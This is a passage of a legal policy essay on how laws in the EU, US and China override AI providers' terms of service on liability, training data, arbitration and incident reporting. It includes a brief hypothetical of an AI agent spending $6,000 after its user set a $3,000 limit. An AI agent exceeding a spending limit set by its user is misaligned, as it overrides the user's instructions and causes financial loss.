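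With less than four months left before the deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing the directive into national law, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Another 12 states had drafts and seven had taken early steps. Reed Smith found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

Germany has since updated its product liability law. The Bundestag, the lower house of its parliament, scheduled a vote for 8 October (Hausding 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*). It passed the law that month, and the new rules apply from 9 December (Nicolas 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December, according to Januschewsky, so the photographer would have a clearer claim in Germany than in Austria. Northern Ireland must also adopt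 the directive, although it is outside the EU, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*.

Member states generally may not make the rules stricter or looser, but some differences will remain. Finland will not let manufacturers argue that nobody could have discovered the defect. Finland and Sweden have also drafted rules that make it easier for injured people to qualify for a lighter burden of proof. Reed Smith thinks courts may have to decide whether the directive allows this.

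### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove some claims that depend on a company's fault. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. The proposal dealt with claims outside contract, so it would not have given the photographer a general way around her liability cap. It could have helped people with claims that the product rules exclude, such as discrimination.

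In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted them to cover the testing and development of AI as well as finished products. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) links the renewed interest to recent incidents involving AI agents, some of which happened before commercial release. The new product rules are poorly suited to incidents before release, because a manufacturer can defend itself by showing that it never put the product on the market or into service.

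Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. That is a reasonable argument against more safety duties, but it does not address compensation. The AI Act lets authorities fine a provider, but the fine does not go to the person harmed by the provider's model.

### American bills and state laws

Two bills in the US Senate would restrict providers' terms directly. One is Senate bill 2367, the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act, which Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in July 2025. It would let people sue companies that use their personal data or copyrighted work, including to train AI, without express prior consent. For these claims, companies could not enforce arbitration clauses or class-action waivers that users had accepted before the dispute. Users with the same complaint about training could then bring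 a single case in open court.

The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley introduced with Dick Durbin in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal product liability claim. That would settle, for future cases, whether a chatbot is a product or a service, a central dispute in the suicide lawsuits against OpenAI. The bill would also restrict contract terms that waive rights or unreasonably limit a developer's liability. Unlike the EU's flat ban, it would leave judges to decide which limits are unreasonable, so a provider could still defend a cap as reasonable for a cheap service.

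Both bills went to the Senate Judiciary Committee. They will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

States have moved faster, though their laws don't always ban waivers. California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires safeguards such as a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Anyone injured by a violation can claim the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. A provider would struggle to remove that right through its terms, because California's Civil Code does not let a private agreement override a law made for a public reason, and it voids contracts that excuse a company's own violations of law.

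Another California law, AB 316, bars a company from arguing in its defence that its AI caused the harm autonomously. It does not address liability caps, so a user with a purely financial loss may still recover very little.

A New York bill introduced in 2025, S5668, would bar businesses from disclaiming liability when their chatbots give users materially wrong information that causes financial loss. The proposal resembles the outcome in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. The bill would have to be reintroduced if the legislature did not pass it by the end of its 2025–26 session.

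### What federal law leaves to the states

States can restrict liability caps and disclaimers because contract law is mostly state law. They have much less power over arbitration. In *Marmet Health Care Center v. Brown* (2012), families had sued nursing homes over the deaths of relatives, and West Virginia's highest court refused to enforce arbitration clauses signed before the harm occurred. The US Supreme Court unanimously held that federal arbitration law overrides such a rule. A state that exempted deaths linked to chatbots from arbitration would face the same problem.

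The user keeps the state-law right in arbitration but may lose any practical way to enforce it. Someone with a $1,000 claim under SB 243 might have to bring it alone, because *Concepcion* protects class waivers in arbitration agreements. A state can partly avoid this problem by bringing its own suit against the provider, since it is not bound by an arbitration agreement it never signed.

In 2022, Congress made an exception to federal arbitration law that lets people who allege sexual harassment or sexual assault refuse arbitration and class waivers they had accepted earlier. Senate bill 2367 would do much the same for data claims.

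The federal government has also challenged state AI laws more broadly. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the Justice Department to create a task force to fight such laws in court, told the Commerce Department to identify those it considered too burdensome, and asked for proposed federal legislation to override them. The order cannot itself repeal state laws, though Congress could override them by statute. If Congress did so without replacing the protections they provide, more questions would be left to providers' terms.

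### Laws that put terms into contracts

European privacy law requires some of the terms that business customers value. Under the GDPR, a company that processes personal data for a customer must have a contract limiting it to the customer's documented instructions. The contract must also require confidentiality and the deletion or return of the data when the service ends. This helps explain why OpenAI's business agreement includes a data processing addendum. Some of the gap between business and consumer terms therefore comes from legislation rather than business customers' bargaining power.

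California's AI Transparency Act uses contracts to keep hidden markers in AI-generated images, video and audio. It covers generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. Under a 2025 amendment, it takes effect on 2 August 2026. A provider that licenses such a system to another company must require that company, by contract, to preserve the system's ability to add the markers. A provider that learns the company has disabled this ability must revoke the licence within 96 hours.

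The contract lets California enforce its rule through the provider, which knows who its licensees are. But this works best when the provider controls access to the model. Revoking a licence does not delete weights that someone has already downloaded, as Meta found when it tried to remove early copies of Llama.

China gives contracts a wider role. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers to sign agreements with registered users on each side's rights and duties. If a provider finds someone using the service for illegal activity, it must act under the law and the agreement, for example by warning the user or suspending the service. It must also keep records and report to the authorities.

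China's labelling rules of September 2025 require providers to explain in their user agreements how they label AI-generated content. If a user asks for output without a visible label, the provider may supply it only after the agreement makes clear that the user is responsible for labelling it. The provider must also keep a record for at least six months.

These laws make it harder to treat terms of service as purely private rules. When a provider suspends a Chinese user's account, it may be carrying out government policy. This arrangement requires little work from the state, but it gives the provider a reason to suspend users in doubtful cases, because the regulator may punish it for doing too little.

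### Mistral's limit on reporting incidents

A contract can also work against a public rule. Of the six services that Pandit and colleagues studied, only Mistral's Le Chat mentioned the EU's AI Act in its terms. The November 2025 version prohibited the "customer" from reporting any "serious incident" to an authority unless AI laws required the report, and it did not distinguish businesses from individual consumers.

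The AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, which include a death, serious harm to health and serious damage to property. A business using such a system must inform the provider first and then the authorities. Someone using a chatbot privately has no such duty, so the exception in Mistral's clause would not help a consumer. It would not help many businesses yet either, because the EU has postponed the main duties for one large group of high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026).

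A duty to notify Mistral would serve the sensible purposes the clause may have had, without stopping anyone from contacting an authority. The company may be able to fix a fault faster if it hears about it first, and several customers reporting the same event could confuse an investigation.

The clause also fits badly with the rest of the AI Act, which lets anyone complain to the national authority if they have grounds to believe that a company has broken the Act. A court would be unlikely to let standard terms remove that right. Consumers could also challenge the clause under the unfair-terms directive. An employee who learns of a breach at work has stronger protection, because EU whistleblower law expressly forbids contracts from waiving that protection. Protection is less certain for a customer who reports a serious incident without evidence that anyone broke the law.

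California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, bars large developers from using contracts that stop certain safety employees from reporting catastrophic risks to the authorities, but it does not protect customers. The federal act on consumer reviews would probably protect an American who publicly criticised a chatbot, but it was not written with reports to regulators in mind.

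## When the law should displace provider terms

Legislatures have overridden provider terms one problem at a time, with separate laws on injuries, consumer reviews and whistleblowing. These laws don't reflect any general view of which questions a company and its customers should settle between themselves. One way to form such a view is to set out the best argument for enforcing the terms as written and check how much of it is sound.

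### The case for leaving it to contract

A defender of provider terms could argue as follows:

1. Providers know their products better than legislators and judges do.
2. Providers can change their terms in days, while a statute can take years.
3. Competition punishes providers that use bad terms.
4. A user who dislikes the terms can leave.
5. The terms don't harm outsiders.
6. The law should therefore enforce the terms, except in cases such as fraud.

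Russell Korobkin, a law professor at UCLA, illustrates the economics in *Bounded Rationality, Standard Form Contracts, and Unconscionability* (2003). Suppose a full warranty adds $10 to a seller's costs and buyers value it at $15. If buyers consider warranties when choosing a seller, every seller will offer one, because a seller that dropped it could cut its price by only $10 and would lose its customers. If buyers value the warranty at only $5, no seller will offer it, and a law requiring it would make buyers pay $10 for something they value at $5.

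Providers know their products better than lawmakers do, but this is a weaker reason to defer to their terms than it seems. OpenAI knows far more than Congress about how often ChatGPT misreads an insurance policy. That is a good reason to let OpenAI describe its product, and an equally good reason to make it pay for mistakes it could have prevented. Some companies also put little of their knowledge into their terms. Newman and Sawicki found that Adept AI had apparently published a template with the governing law and place of arbitration left blank.

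David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, offers an explanation for such carelessness in *Defeating the Empire of Forms* (2023). Phones and tablets made it almost free to show people a contract and record their agreement, so companies now attach contracts to tiny transactions without thinking much about what they gain. He admits that his history is impressionistic.

Statutes do become outdated. American sales law generally requires a written contract for goods worth $500 or more, a threshold set in the 1950s, when $500 was worth thousands of today's dollars. According to Hoffman, no state adopted a proposal to raise the threshold to $5,000.

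But speed helps users only if providers use it for users' benefit, and almost all AI contracts let the provider change the terms without the user's agreement. Hoffman also cites research showing that lawyers rarely rewrite contracts after court rulings, and are slow to do so even in high-value deals. Specific legislation seems to work better, as OpenAI's European terms suggest.

### Can a few careful readers protect everyone else?

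Users who never read the terms might still get good ones if enough other people read them. Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde made the classic argument for this in *Intervening in Markets on the Basis of Imperfect Information* (1979). If a seller can't tell buyers who compare offers from buyers who don't, or finds it too expensive to write separate contracts for them, it has to offer everyone the deal that attracts those who compare.

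Their model of prices shows how many careful buyers a market needs. In their example, a clothes dryer costs the seller $200 in variable costs and sells for $400 in a competitive market, with the other $200 covering fixed costs and a normal return. Buyers will pay at most $500. A seller that raised its price to $500 would earn $300 instead of $200 above its variable costs on each dryer, but would keep only the customers who visit a single shop. It would need to keep two-thirds of its sales to break even. If at least a third of buyers compare prices, the increase doesn't pay. The general condition for a competitive price is:

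share of buyers who compare ≥ 1 − F ÷ (L − c)

Here F is the fixed cost per unit at the seller's most efficient output, L is the most buyers will pay, and c is the variable cost per unit. For the dryer, 1 − 200 ÷ 300 gives one third. Schwartz and Wilde cited evidence that at least 35% of buyers of such goods visited more than one shop.

Contract terms attract far less attention. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked the browsing of 45,091 households for a month as they visited 66 software companies. They left out companies that made buyers accept the licence at checkout, so opening it was a free choice. Only about one or two in 1,000 shoppers opened the licence, however the study defined a shopper. Half of those who did spent no more than 29 seconds on it, although an average licence would take at least eight minutes to read. The published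 version (2014), which covered 90 companies, reached the same result.

Bakos and colleagues also estimated what one buyer-friendly term, a promise of maintenance and support, would cost a seller. The seller would earn more by losing every shopper who reads the terms than by offering that promise, and this would probably hold even if ten times as many shoppers read them. The calculation could be similar for a chatbot. Suppose a provider earns $10 a month from each subscriber, and 0.2% of subscribers would leave over a harsh clause. Losing them would cost the provider two cents a month per original subscriber, so the clause is profitable if it saves more than that.

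The study is old, and it doesn't rule out that companies write fair terms to protect their reputations. A journalist who reads one clause can inform thousands of people who never open the contract. Bakos and colleagues thought the main obstacle was understanding the terms rather than finding them, and a chatbot can now summarise a contract in seconds. Press coverage and chatbot summaries help most with terms that people already care about, such as training on private chats, and few users would think to ask about a merger clause.

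Schwartz and Wilde's argument has a bigger problem in the AI market, because providers can treat careful and careless customers differently. Companies with lawyers get a separate contract, often with a ban on training and cover against copyright claims, so their scrutiny does little to improve the terms consumers get. Opt-outs have a similar effect within the consumer contract, because a careful reader can turn off training and opt out of arbitration in a few minutes, and then has less reason to demand better terms for everyone.

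Korobkin explains why competition can make unnoticed terms worse. Buyers compare only a few features of a product, and price is nearly always one of them. In his example, buyers ignore the warranty. A seller that drops it saves $10 and can undercut its rivals, who then have to drop theirs too. Buyers pay $10 less but lose something they value at $15. A provider with a high liability cap would face the same pressure unless its customers knew to look for the cap.

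### Leaving, and harm to outsiders

A subscriber can cancel at the end of the month, which protects her fairly well against high prices and bad answers but poorly against harsh terms. Newman and Sawicki imagine a user whose contract contains only the kinds of clause found in more than half of their sample. She could not sue in court or claim for negligence, she would probably recover at most $100, and the provider could change the terms at any time. Not every contract combines all these clauses, but a user who left one provider over them would probably find most of them at the next. Cancelling also can't undo an injury or remove a conversation from a model already trained on it.

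The premise about outsiders is partly right, because a contract can't take away the claims of someone who never accepted it. But users can hand over information about other people, as the consultant in Dublin did with the factory manager's diagnosis. Terms that discourage users from suing also give providers less reason to be careful, which leaves outsiders less protected too. Hoffman makes a similar argument about form contracts in general, that arbitration may suit an individual customer but society loses when companies no longer expect to pay for large numbers of small wrongs.

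### Radin's objection and the defenders' replies

The legal scholar Margaret Jane Radin objects to boilerplate on more than economic grounds. Her *Boilerplate* (2013) argues that companies use it to delete rights that legislatures and courts created, without real agreement from the people who lose them. Newman and Sawicki quote her later warning about "mass governance by information that we do not see and cannot manage". On Radin's view, someone who unknowingly gives up a jury trial has lost something important even if doing so makes her subscription cheaper.

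In a reply to Radin that Hoffman cites, Omri Ben-Shahar points out that people don't read the law's default rules either. Those rules come from many sources, and boilerplate at least puts them in one document. In *Hill v. Gateway 2000* (1997), a case about terms that arrived in the box with a computer, Judge Frank Easterbrook argued that making sales staff read four pages of terms over the phone would bore some customers and drive others away. Stephen Ware, who defends arbitration clauses, argues that anything that lowers a business's costs tends over time to lower its prices.

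Ben-Shahar is right that removing boilerplate would not give users rules they had chosen, but the replacement rules could still be fairer. A provider writes its terms for its own benefit, whereas legislators answer to users as well as companies, and judges hear both sides. Ware's argument is harder to assess. Users benefit from lower prices only if they save more than the lost rights were worth, and people who don't know about a clause can't show through their purchases whether they think the trade is worthwhile.

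Robert Hillman and Jeffrey Rachlinski take a more moderate position in *Standard-Form Contracting in the Electronic Age* (2002). They think courts can handle online terms with the tools they developed for paper contracts, including unconscionability and Llewellyn's blanket assent, though some online practices need closer scrutiny. Their approach avoids sweeping reform but keeps the weaknesses of unconscionability as a remedy.

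### Which terms the law should override

The argument for contract is convincing for some terms and weak for others. Five questions help to tell them apart:

- Do enough users notice the term for competition to improve it?
- Can the provider or the user prevent the harm more cheaply?
- Do outsiders bear part of the harm?
- Can anyone undo the harm?
- Can the provider change the bargain later?

When users don't notice a term, its survival in the market is poor evidence that they want it. But an unnoticed term isn't necessarily bad, so the law needs a further reason to intervene. That reason is strongest when the provider could have cheaply prevented a permanent harm. Large businesses can usually study the terms, negotiate and refuse later changes, so the main reason to override their contracts is harm to other people.

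| Matter | What the five questions suggest | Consumers | Large businesses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output ownership | Most users get it already, but they may miss an unusual clause and struggle to recover rights they give away | Leave to contract, but require separate agreement before a user gives up copyright | Leave to contract |
| Training on customer data | Chats can contain outsiders' information, and training is hard to undo | Require an opt-in | Leave to contract, but protect outsiders' privacy rights |
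| Liability for injury | The provider can test its model, and the harm may be permanent or affect outsiders | Void limits on liability | Let companies divide the cost, but not limit the injured person's claim |
| Liability for financial loss | Few users notice caps, but users can prevent some losses and money can repair them | Allow reasonable caps, except for gross negligence or agents that break clear limits | Leave to contract |
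| Bans on rival models | Few consumers care, but researchers and people who want more choice may lose out | Void broad bans and bans on good-faith research | Allow narrow, negotiated bans, subject to competition law |

A provider's power to change its terms later affects every row. It could offer good terms at sign-up, then replace them once users have years of work stored on its service. Any mandatory protection should therefore also apply to later versions of the contract.

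Providers should need users to opt in before training on their data, because a user who agrees by mistake may never get her data out of a finished model, while one who refuses by mistake can agree later. Providers would have less data, but they could offer users something in return for it.

An opt-in still doesn't protect the factory manager, because the consultant can't consent for him. Pandit and colleagues recommend that providers be liable for the data they use, including for training. A company that chooses to train on a chat would then have a reason to filter it properly.

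Financial loss is the most difficult category. The photographer could have asked her insurer whether her policy covered floods, probably for free, so she could have prevented that loss more cheaply than OpenAI. But if she tells an AI agent to spend no more than $3,000 and it spends $6,000, she has already taken the obvious precaution. A provider that can build a spending limit into its agent should not be able to make her pay for the overspend.

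Pandit and colleagues also say that providers should not restrict outputs for which users are responsible. This rule would help a shop that wants to train a model to sort its email, but it goes too far if it also protects a competitor that copies a model through thousands of fake accounts.

Small businesses should get many of the same protections as consumers. A garden centre with two employees is no more likely than a consumer to negotiate with OpenAI, and much less able than a large company to pay for a lawsuit.

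### Better notice and opt-in defaults

The mildest reform would make people notice the terms that matter. Schwartz himself later proposed one with Ian Ayres in *The No Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law*. Companies would find out what customers expect from a contract. They could then enforce a term that was worse than customers expected only if they disclosed it in a warning box with a standard government border. To prevent overuse, companies would have to leave terms that met expectations out of the box and list the rest in order of importance. If subscribers expected OpenAI to pay for serious losses, it would have to disclose its liability cap in the box to enforce it.

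The warning box is much better than a longer contract in larger print, but disclosure has had only modest effects. Bakos and colleagues cite a study of the Truth in Lending Act, which made American lenders disclose interest rates. The study found that the share of families who could estimate their own rate accurately rose from about 14% to 21%. An interest rate is also much easier to understand than a liability cap.

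Newman and Sawicki warn that stricter notice rules could encourage harsh terms by showing companies how to make them enforceable. They cite an experiment by Tess Wilkinson-Ryan in which disclosing unenforceable terms made people more likely to believe those terms were binding. Warnings also don't help outsiders, or users who find the same warning on every competing product.

An opt-in default is a better remedy for training because it protects inattentive users. It can still fail if the provider keeps asking until the user gives in, so the law would have to limit repeated requests. Hartzog (2024), in *Two AI Truths and a Lie*, is more sceptical about consent. He expects companies to take all the data they can and people to get used to it. He thinks lawmakers need to impose duties and design rules on companies as well as setting protective defaults, which seems right for sensitive information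 about outsiders.

### Void clauses still deter people

Voiding a clause protects users who never noticed it, at least if they reach court. Newman and Sawicki want Congress to void the indemnities that could make ordinary users pay AI companies' costs from copyright claims. They also argue that AI companies have less reason to seek a compromise with copyright owners in Congress if they can pass the liability to their users. Internet companies sought such a compromise in the 1990s because they feared liability for their users' copying.

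A void clause can still do a lot of harm outside court. Hoffman examined 15 years of leases that landlords had used in Philadelphia evictions. The share excusing the landlord from liability rose from around 55% in 2000 to about 80%, and the share disclaiming the landlord's duty to provide a habitable home rose from around 35% to 65%, although both kinds of clause are nominally unenforceable in Pennsylvania. Hoffman also cites studies showing that tenants look to their leases to learn their rights, and that employees obey non-compete clauses even in states that don't enforce them.

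Fine print can affect people who ignored it when they signed. *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud* (Furth-Matzkin and Sommers, 2019) reports four studies of consumers and fraud, which found that unread clauses had a significant psychological effect once people discovered the deception. The studies did not measure how chatbot users react to a liability cap, but someone who has just lost money has a good reason to look it up.

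Penalties give companies a reason to remove void clauses. California has voided non-compete clauses in employment contracts since 1872, but employers kept using them. Newman and Sawicki note that some states now fine companies for each worker whose contract contains a void non-compete. They suggest both voiding and penalising one-sided AI terms, particularly when a provider combines several. If a state banned only class waivers, for example, liability caps and disclaimers would still keep many injured users from suing.

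One-sided clauses do have a combined effect, but a penalty for using too many of them would be hard to apply fairly because a provider couldn't know in advance how many was too many. It would be better to fine companies only for clauses that a statute or regulator has already banned by name.

### Hoffman's Statute Against Forms

Hoffman goes much further and proposes a state law under which courts would not enforce written contracts for goods or services worth less than $100, or for open-ended work that pays less than $15 an hour. Custom and the ordinary law of contract would supply the missing terms. Hoffman calls the $100 limit somewhat arbitrary. He thinks companies would rarely replace written terms with spoken ones, because reciting a choice-of-law clause would drive customers away.

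The novelist with the free ChatGPT account would no longer face a liability cap or a class-action waiver. She might also lose the benefit of OpenAI's written promises, because the statute doesn't distinguish good terms from bad ones. It's unclear whether the statute would cover paying subscribers. A $20 monthly subscription is below the limit if courts count one month, but above it if they count a year. Hoffman leaves courts to decide a similar question about services that charge no money but collect users' data, which may be worth hundreds of dollars to the company.

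The statute exempts contracts that other laws require to be in writing, such as copyright transfers, so Leonardo's clause taking a free user's copyright might survive while an ordinary licence to improve the service would not. A provider might try to save its whole contract by including a copyright transfer.

Hoffman expects his law to reduce arbitration without conflicting with the Federal Arbitration Act, because it would make whole contracts unenforceable instead of singling out arbitration clauses. That may be optimistic, since the federal act protects written arbitration agreements, and a company would argue that a state can't avoid the act by refusing to enforce the written contract. Voiding particular clauses seems better for chatbots, because even a free account can raise serious questions about injury, privacy and copyright.

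### Price, innovation and regulators' mistakes

Subscribers would pay for mandatory protection. Since a chatbot's financial risks are so hard to price, this is a good reason to keep reasonable caps on liability for financial loss. It is a weaker reason to cap liability for physical injury, because the injured person pays if the provider doesn't, and the provider is usually better placed to spread the cost.

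Liability could also slow innovation. A start-up may struggle to buy insurance that Google can easily afford, and providers might make their models refuse more questions. Those would be real losses, but Korobkin's reasoning about warranties applies to safety too. If customers can't tell which model is safer, a company that pays for more testing risks losing business to a cheaper rival that doesn't. Liability for injuries reduces the advantage of spending less on testing.

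Regulators can also make mistakes, and a bad rule affects every provider. Schwartz and Wilde argue that ignorance among buyers isn't enough to justify intervention, and that the state should ask whether the market is producing uncompetitive prices or terms. Rules can also disappear for political reasons. In 2017 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau barred financial companies from using arbitration clauses to block class actions. Congress overturned the rule that year and, as Hoffman explains, prevented the bureau from issuing a similar one.

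Korobkin would have legislatures require particular terms where they could identify good ones in advance, and leave the rest to courts. Courts would refuse to enforce an unnoticed term only if the buyer had strong proof that it cost buyers more than it saved sellers. This division suits AI fairly well. Legislators already know enough to void limits on liability for injury, but they know much less about the money that AI agents will lose. Courts should therefore judge caps on liability for financial losses case by case until there are enough claims to show who could have prevented the losses.
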